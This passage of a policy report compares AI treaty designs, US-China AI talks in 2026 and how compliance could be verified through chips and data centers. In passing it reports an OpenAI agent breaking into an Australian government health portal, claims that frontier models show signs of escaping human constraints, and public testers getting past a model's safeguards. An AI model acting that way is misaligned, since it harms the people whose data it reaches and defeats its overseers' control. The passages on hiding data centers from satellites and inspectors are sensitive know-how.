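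The company could survive on its old chatbot and specialized products, but it would lose the growth that investors in frontier AI are paying for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and require the United States to give up its lead.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could act alone to change a compute limit, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

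Suppose Japan suspected China of hiding chips. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If Japan was not satisfied, it could ask the council for a surprise inspection. But an inspection requires the consent of both council members, so China could refuse, and a formal finding that China had broken the treaty would apparently need Chinese consent too. The great powers would have much the same protection that their vetoes give them in the Security Council. They would rely on their own intelligence agencies to catch each other, and on the technical body's data, which it must share with both of them in full.

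The United States and China could amend the treaty whenever they agreed, while other members could only suggest changes. The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This requirement goes further than any withdrawal clause Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier treaties. A great power that had decided to race again would probably not comply, but its refusal would give the other great power an early warning.

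Scher and colleagues judged that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at the time. Besides the lack of political will, they saw a risk that further advances in AI could make it less effective. They assumed that existing models could not contribute much to AI research by themselves, which seemed true in August 2025, so monitors could concentrate on training. A year later, AI was leading a substantial share of Anthropic's research. So a treaty that froze training today would also have to control what existing models work on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to verify.

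MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. Its *Summary* describes a path that begins with a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure channels, warn each other of major training runs and test ways of checking compliance. Binding limits would follow.

### A treaty that waits for evidence of danger

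Under the MIRI draft, a model above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal unless it has an exemption, even if it would be harmless. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, which would let developers pass a compute threshold and stop them only if the risk proved too high. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would test each model above it during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

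Governments would give up much less under this proposal than under a halt, as long as models kept passing, so they might find it easier to sign. But the proposal leaves the institutes to decide what risk is unacceptable, and researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. In the view of Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, a model's success on a test does not prove it dangerous. A model can answer biology questions and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, would instead make developers prove that their models are safe.

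When the evidence about a model is unclear, as it usually is, the model goes ahead if regulators must prove danger but stops if developers must prove safety. No existing test can certify a frontier model as safe, so strictly requiring developers to prove safety would stop nearly all frontier models, and the conditional treaty would become a halt much like MIRI's.

The institutes might also have to rely on each other's findings. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. The United States would then depend on a Chinese institute to report that a Chinese model was too dangerous, and vice versa. The MIRI draft avoids this for training runs by requiring approval from both countries' inspectors.

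Scher and colleagues also object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability. A test might reveal the ability only once the model exists, and governments would then have to control the use of that model as well as the training of similar ones.

### Plan A: slow down, then pause

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a third design. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads the group, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI race ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario presents Plan A, the group's name for what it thinks governments should do. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

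In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes in data centers that both sides can monitor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040, once researchers know how to make more powerful systems safe. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

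The MIRI draft would restrict AI research, because a published shortcut could help someone build dangerous AI below the compute limits. Plan A would instead make frontier companies publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods and hidden biases. Companies would still keep customers' conversations and the finished models' files private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a similar hope, that people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop them.

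The two plans also disagree about whether people need smarter AI to make AI safe. In an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. Plan A would therefore build AIs as capable as top experts, keep them in guarded data centers and put vast numbers of them to work on safety. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first such AIs could solve the problem, or that anyone could trust their work. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the team behind Plan A as saying that people should prefer a full stop if they think a deal would be stable and that more capable AI would add little to safety. The team fears that a full stop would collapse within about a decade.

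Because any deal might collapse, Plan A would put each side's new data centers where the other could reach them. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal ended, those data centers would be destroyed, so neither country could use the extra computing power to develop AI faster than before.

| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
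| Trigger | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Safety institutes find a model's risk unacceptable | A deal in 2029; a pause in 2035, when AI matches top experts |
| Scope | Training, chips and some AI research | Models above a compute threshold, their developers and cloud providers | Frontier training and research, and the chips they use |
| Duration | Unlimited, possibly decades | No fixed term; pauses apply to particular models | Slow progress to 2035, then a pause to 2040 or later |
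| Exit | Both powers agree to lift the limits, or a member leaves with 12 months' notice and gives up its chips | The institutes accept that the model's risk is tolerable | Researchers solve alignment, or the deal fails and the new data centers are destroyed |

Plan A would restrain AI less than MIRI's halt but change society more. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo as saying, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles each year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe.

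### What evidence would end a halt?

A government that joins a halt will want to know how it ends. In a July 2026 paper, Finke examines the exit terms of eight sets of agreements, including the main nuclear treaties and the Montreal Protocol. The agreements set out how an unhappy member can leave, but none gives specific criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end.

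The simplest condition for ending the halt is a date. Everyone can tell when it has passed, but AI may not be safe by then, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. Governments could instead wait for a period without AI accidents. But models that cause no harm under tight limits might still be dangerous without them, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

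Finke considers progress in safety the most accurate condition for ending a halt, though it is harder to verify. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments look for a field of alignment research with years of success, expert agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A more concrete condition might be that a capable model resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that came close to meeting this condition. In about 3,000 hours of attacks, no paid tester got past its safeguards on all ten test cases. But several people did so within five days when the developers opened the test to the public, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have ended its halt too early.

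### Who decides that it is safe?

Experts could judge the evidence, but governments might not accept their conclusions. Finke recommends a compromise in which the halt lasts five years and a new organization uses that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member governments would then vote on the proposal. If they could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

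The rule for handling a deadlock may matter more than the conditions for lifting the limits. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in place unless Washington and Beijing both agree to lift them, so either government can keep them in force. Under a fixed-term treaty, the limits would normally lapse unless the parties renewed them, so either government could end them by refusing to renew. The United States might reject the MIRI draft's rule for fear that China would prolong the halt just to stop America from pulling ahead. China might reject a fixed term because the United States could let the treaty expire as soon as it was ready to race.

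The two papers also disagree about withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken, because a country outside the treaty could catch up while the members were still bound by it. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Scher and colleagues worry more about the departing member, so they want it to give a year's notice and surrender its chips. Since the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, the departure of one of them is the greater danger for now.

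Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but it gives AI a large part in deciding what comes next. According to Astral Codex Ten, people would give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear launches around 2040, once they were very sure it was safe. Under the plan, if the AIs then advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, people should wait. Giving AI the final say over nuclear launches would cross one of the red lines that campaigners have suggested, so many supporters of a treaty would reject this part of the plan.

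### What would everyone else get?

All three designs depend on American and Chinese consent, but the MIRI draft and Plan A would also let those two governments set the terms for everyone else. Under the MIRI draft, a university in Nairobi that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10²² FLOP would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. Kenya could stay out of the treaty, but members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips, and it could face sanctions or force if it seemed to be working towards superintelligence.

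Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster and that no treaty would work without the United States and China. They expect the council might add other countries with power over AI development, and they compare it to the board that governs the International Atomic Energy Agency. That board has 35 members, however, which makes it much broader than the proposed council.

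The MIRI draft is fairer in one respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep the weapons it denied to others. The draft's compute limits would also apply to the United States and China. But the technical body could inspect sensitive sites, such as military data centers, less strictly and with less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might consider this unfair.

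The MIRI draft offers other countries security and the right to own and use AI chips under supervision if they join. Plan A offers them data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising incentives are shared benefits and trade. Members could, for example, refuse to trade AI products with countries that did not meet the treaty's standards.

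Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries in Plan A as observers without a real vote and calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary. It says the companies and factories behind AI chips are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Washington usually got its way with the Dutch on export controls, which partly supports this. But a treaty would need inspectors in Taiwanese and South Korean factories for years, and their work would be much easier if the hosts were willing. Taiwan is a special problem because China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

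The countries that host Plan A's data centers would take on the most risk. Plan A puts China's data centers in Canada because the United States could easily seize them there, and America's in Mongolia because China could do the same. Both hosts would receive money and jobs, but each would also be agreeing to be the first place a great power sends its forces if the deal fails. They could reasonably ask for a vote on the rules in exchange.

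## How far have Washington and Beijing gone towards a deal?

All three treaty designs need the consent of the United States and China. So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. As of 5 December 2026, they have not agreed on any limit on AI development. Their leaders met three times in 2026, but neither government has announced a cap on training, a ban on any type of system or a right to inspect the other.

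### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this understanding, but it was not a treaty, included no checks and covered only nuclear weapons.

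Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists (GCSP, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, 2026).

Bessent's counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator. They met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented their AI talks as part of wider trade consultations. Either side can therefore exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but a quarrel over tariffs could also stall the AI talks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the Americans proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that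 affect national security.

### Two accounts of one summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own account of the results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
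| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Limit on development | None | None |

The American and Chinese accounts match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference has no practical effect, but it is a good reason to check any American description of an agreement against the Chinese one.

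Both accounts are soft law and create no legal duty, so either president could end the arrangement by no longer sending anyone to the talks. The incident channel is not enforceable either. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report, and neither government has mentioned a penalty.

It is unclear whether the channel is working yet. CCTV quotes Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, as saying around the start of October that he understood it had begun operating. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent described the channel in a speech on 10 November without giving a start date or explaining how the two sides would handle alerts. Bessent's account is safer to rely on because he is closer to the negotiations.

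Commentators often compare the channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum to set up the hotline in June 1963 and had it running about ten weeks later, which is roughly how long it has now been since the Washington summit. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel does not yet have a definition of the events that would require notice.

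### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump also said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but he did not specify any.

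The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, that would violate the first version but not the second.

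Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The agreement is therefore weaker than the Lima understanding, which both governments published. Bessent's description may be accurate, but Trump had already misjudged China's position once. On the morning of the Washington summit, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control.

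Human involvement can also be a very weak safeguard. According to CCTV, CNN reported in September that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer discovered the mistake just before they acted. A rule that merely required human involvement would have permitted the boarding, because the analyst was human.

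### What Washington wants

Trump's public position is that the United States should win the AI race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Two days before the Washington summit, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That position fits the low-risk version of the two-state game, in which racing benefits a state.

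Bessent has taken much the same view while running the talks. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Just before the negotiations he said "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He can believe this and still want an incident channel, because one does not slow American companies down.

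Domestic politics also favors a modest deal. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, particularly in farming states. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips and could help Trump at home. Polls show that many voters would welcome tougher AI rules, but more soybean sales would bring quicker and more visible benefits.

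Washington has become stricter on chips during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover data centers in other countries, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power from chips they were not allowed to buy. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the best chip China can buy under license. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, so this was a bad moment for Trump to offer concessions on chips.

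### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders have several reasons to talk, and fear of AI appears to be one. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials read Qiushi for guidance, so the essay is better evidence of what Beijing believes than a speech to foreigners would be, though it does not commit the government to anything.

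China is also preparing rules at home. On 3 November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In a deal, Beijing could offer a promise that its companies already follow these rules. But safety standards are not limits on capability, and China has not said it will slow its AI development.

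Xi's government also wants to lead the countries that American policy leaves out. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes the organization as a way to share AI with the developing world. In September, Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Members like Pakistan might support a ban on AI-designed weapons, but they could see a treaty cap on compute as another kind of export control.

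Xi sought relief from the chip controls as one of his main requests in Washington, according to Roytburg. On 6 November, He Lifeng's side expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions in a call with Bessent (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative*). But Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply. Both accounts could be true if Beijing mainly wants better chips and the equipment to make them. Bessent also has an interest in making the controls look harmless.

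The United States could sell China more chips in return for Chinese limits on AI, but China would then have more computing power for a breakout if it later abandoned the deal. If the United States refused to sell, China would have less reason to accept limits that keep it behind.

### Is either side sincere?

Analysts in each country suspect the other government of ulterior motives for the talks. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from a Washington think tank, interprets Xi's conduct at the May summit as an attempt to gain time and avoid new tariffs and export controls. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said before the September summit that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and that it would tighten its export controls anyway. The tightening in November fits that prediction, but the United States was still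 well ahead of China on the capability measures.

Others are more hopeful. Scholars at Fudan University, in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), thought the May meeting had made the two countries' dealings on AI more practical. Analysts cited by CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

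These readings are compatible, since a government can fear losing control of AI and also use talks about it to get chips or delay tariffs. So far, neither government has given up anything it wanted. Washington has kept its lead and its chip controls, and Beijing has kept its plans to catch up. Both sides have given up very little to take part in the talks, so their willingness to attend is weak evidence that they would accept a treaty.

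More evidence may come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, and on 10 January 2027, when their trade truce runs out. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip limits, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as threats to the improved relationship.

### Where their interests overlap

A narrow agreement needs less trust than a treaty. In September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that governments start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's promises. GCSP, a Swiss security institute, finds that policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

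The table ranks possible subjects by how much each government would have to reveal for the other to check its compliance, starting with the least.

| Subject | Smallest useful agreement | What the other side would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Companies must block help with weapons in the models they release | Only the released models |
| Incident reporting | Prompt notice of agreed types of incident | Details of failures, after they happen |
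| Testing before release | Shared methods, then shared results | Test results for unreleased models, or the models themselves |
| Limit on development | A cap on training | Chips, data centers and records of their use |
| Human control of military decisions | A person approves each major operation | Military command systems |

Biological misuse comes first because neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons and outsiders can test a public model without anyone's permission. But many leading Chinese models are free to download, and users can remove their safeguards. A strict rule might stop some of these models from being released, which would hurt China more than the United States. The rule also would not reveal a secret government program. The Biological Weapons Convention had the same weakness, which let the Soviet Union cheat.

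Incident reporting is already on the agenda, but a government can report only what it knows. One of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026. According to CCTV, the company did not notice until August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing for at least a month, even with a perfect hotline. Companies would first need a legal deadline for reporting incidents to their own government. GCSP suggests about 72 hours, the period in New York's AI law. It also lists incidents that could count, including stolen model files, harmful cyberattacks by AI acting on its own and serious loss of control.

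Testing before release is more demanding, because companies would be discussing models that their rivals have not seen. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for such tests, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods reveals little about any particular model, so it is a realistic start. Sharing results would be harder, and the two countries have different rules on testing. China already requires a security assessment for many public AI services. Under an order that Trump signed in June, American developers may voluntarily give their government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Beijing could therefore promise that its companies will take a test, but Washington could promise only to ask American companies to take one.

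The two countries are closer on which models to test. GCSP reports that a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress both single out systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training, and systems that crossed it would face closer scrutiny, not a ban. But if the two countries agreed on a number, negotiators would have the shared threshold that ministers in Seoul hoped for and never produced.

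Neither government has offered to let the other check a limit on its AI development. The only restriction that Bessent says both presidents have accepted is human control of military decisions. It was probably easy to accept because nobody has proposed to verify it. Verification would be even harder than for limits on AI development, because no army would let a rival examine its command systems.

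## Could each side check that the other complies?

Researchers have worked out how Washington and Beijing could make many of the checks an AI treaty would need. If both governments agreed, inspectors could probably track newly made chips and watch large, declared data centers. Small hidden data centers would be much harder to find. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors can reliably tell what a chip is computing when its owner is trying to deceive them.

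### Following a chip from factory to use

Most verification plans follow the chips. The journey has five steps, each with its own checks.

| Step | What to observe | Who observes it | Does it work today? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Chips and memory leaving factories | Inspectors at the factories | Technically yes, with the hosts' permission | Customers and order sizes |
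| Sale | Buyers, serial numbers, shipping papers | Exporters, auditors, customs officers | Partly, but smugglers forge papers | Customers and ownership |
| Location | Signals from chips, satellite images | Chipmakers, or anyone with satellite images | Satellites work for large sites; chip signals are in development | Where owners keep their chips |
| Site | The machines and their serial numbers | Visiting inspectors | Yes, but visits are expensive | Layout, security, total computing power |
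| Use | Power, data traffic, counters on chips, code | Resident inspectors, cloud companies | Only with cooperative owners | Training methods, customers' data |

Production is the easiest step to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that monitoring is feasible because there are few suppliers. Each type of AI chip uses a fixed amount of memory, so inspectors could check the number of processors against the memory makers' deliveries. They would also have to count chips at SMIC and other Chinese factories, which would require Beijing's permission.

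Chips become harder to track after they are sold. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate checks on shipping papers as low in effectiveness, because companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership. They suggest a central register of serial numbers and owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, would probably need outside help to run one, since it has a small budget and outdated technology.

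With a register, inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A small sample would expose large-scale diversion. If 5 percent of a company's chips were missing, about 60 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. This would be a light burden on owners, because data centers already swap out faulty chips. But a Chinese company might not want to hand a working chip to American officials, so a treaty would need a neutral place for the check.

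Chips could also be built to help verify their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away, so it cannot be in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the network may have caused the delay.

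This location check gives a result almost immediately, which matters if the response window is short. Nvidia is developing a version, and Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But the check cannot find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse, and anyone who controlled the servers could falsify the results. If Nvidia ran them, Beijing would have to trust an American company. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks only on chips that leave the United States, so China would learn nothing from them about American data centers.

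Visits are more reliable, but cheaters can still deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels to replace servers already sent to China, so inspectors need to test the machines as well as read the labels. Video inspections cost less, but AI can now fake a live video feed, so auditors need to give staff instructions they could not have prepared for.

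### What is the chip doing?

After inspectors find and count the chips, they still need to know whether the chips are running an existing model, which most proposals would allow, or training a new one. Large training runs use a lot of power steadily for weeks. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the chips' owners cooperated in those tests, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work.

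Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors used software to screen 10,000 computing jobs, 10 of which broke the rules, and it correctly classified 95 percent of both the violations and the permitted jobs. It would flag nine or ten violations along with about 500 permitted jobs. Inspectors would then have to look more closely at every flagged job, and the owners would have to reveal more about each one.

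A secure counter on each chip would be a more direct check. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to stop an owner from changing the numbers. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, a treaty could not rely on these counters until about 2032 at the earliest. Ansari also finds that, among 20 hardware mechanisms, the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

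Another approach is to monitor the cable that connects a data center to the outside world, which requires no changes to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that pass through the cable. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal their contents. Inspectors could later ask for a small sample of the data, check it against the fingerprints and rerun the work to see whether the owner had described it truthfully. This would expose far fewer secrets than reading everything, but it is still at the research stage.

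### Three tasks, and the point where one fails

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to be used to violate an agreement must be under control. They divide verification into three tasks.

1. Prevent uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a monitored facility.
2. Detect capacity outside control, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared.
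3. Prevent escape from control, so that monitored chips do not break the rules.

They reviewed eight proposals, which focus most on the third task. They expect the first and third tasks to be technically solvable, because governments could halt chip production or cut a facility's power if all else failed. The second is harder because inspectors have to find something they do not know exists.

Each method of control has what Koopmanschap and Barten call an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which it stops working. As a violation needs less computing power, it can be carried out in a smaller building, until the method can no longer catch it.

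Satellites can detect large data centers more easily than small ones. A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling towers look odd on a building that may cover only 2,000 square meters. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

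The point at which verification fails therefore depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need at least three years to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, so countries could rely heavily on satellites to enforce a limit at that level. The same site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in a month or less. A lower limit stops more of the dangerous training, but it also makes cheating easier to hide.

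The figure of 10,000 H100s comes from one study of open sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also applies only to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

### Chips that have already disappeared

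Smuggled chips would leave a serious gap in verification from a treaty's first day. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. It used two methods. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling. Second, it estimated how many dealers in China sell banned chips and how many each sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

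Smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly 3 percent of the world's AI compute but about a third of China's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of the world market, but the share of China's compute is what matters for an agreement between the two powers. The smuggled chips could fill 660 data centers small enough that satellites would probably miss them.

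Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to settle what happened to missing chips. It had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company at the US government's request. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia was checking one of its own big customers, so its audit is weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

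Rented chips are another gap. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The American limits of November 2026 require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also require licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Location checks cannot enforce the rule on renting, because the chips stay where they are allowed to be, so inspectors would need to see the cloud companies' customer records.

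A treaty could make some of this easier, because Beijing could order the owners of smuggled American chips to register them. China does not ban the sale of these chips, so the owners have little to fear from their own government. But many of the chips were sold in small lots through dozens of dealers. Beijing might honestly declare every chip it knew about and still miss thousands, and Washington would struggle to tell that from cheating.

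### Known sites that inspectors cannot enter

Military data centers are a different gap, because inspectors may not get in even when they know where the sites are. The MIRI draft would allow lighter inspections at such sites. But a military site with 10,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP within three days, so a short period without monitoring would be enough to break the treaty's limit.

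Without entering a site, inspectors could roughly estimate the most computing it can do from its electricity supply. But Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Koopmanschap and Barten would have owners switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify, but an army would probably not accept this for systems it relies on.

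Negotiators could instead let each side keep a small, fixed number of chips in closed sites and have inspectors count the chips going in and out. Each government would then know roughly how much unmonitored computing power its rival had. Under a strict limit such as MIRI's, the allowance would have to be very small. The arrangement would work only if neither side had sites hidden from the inspectors.

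### Checking limits on research

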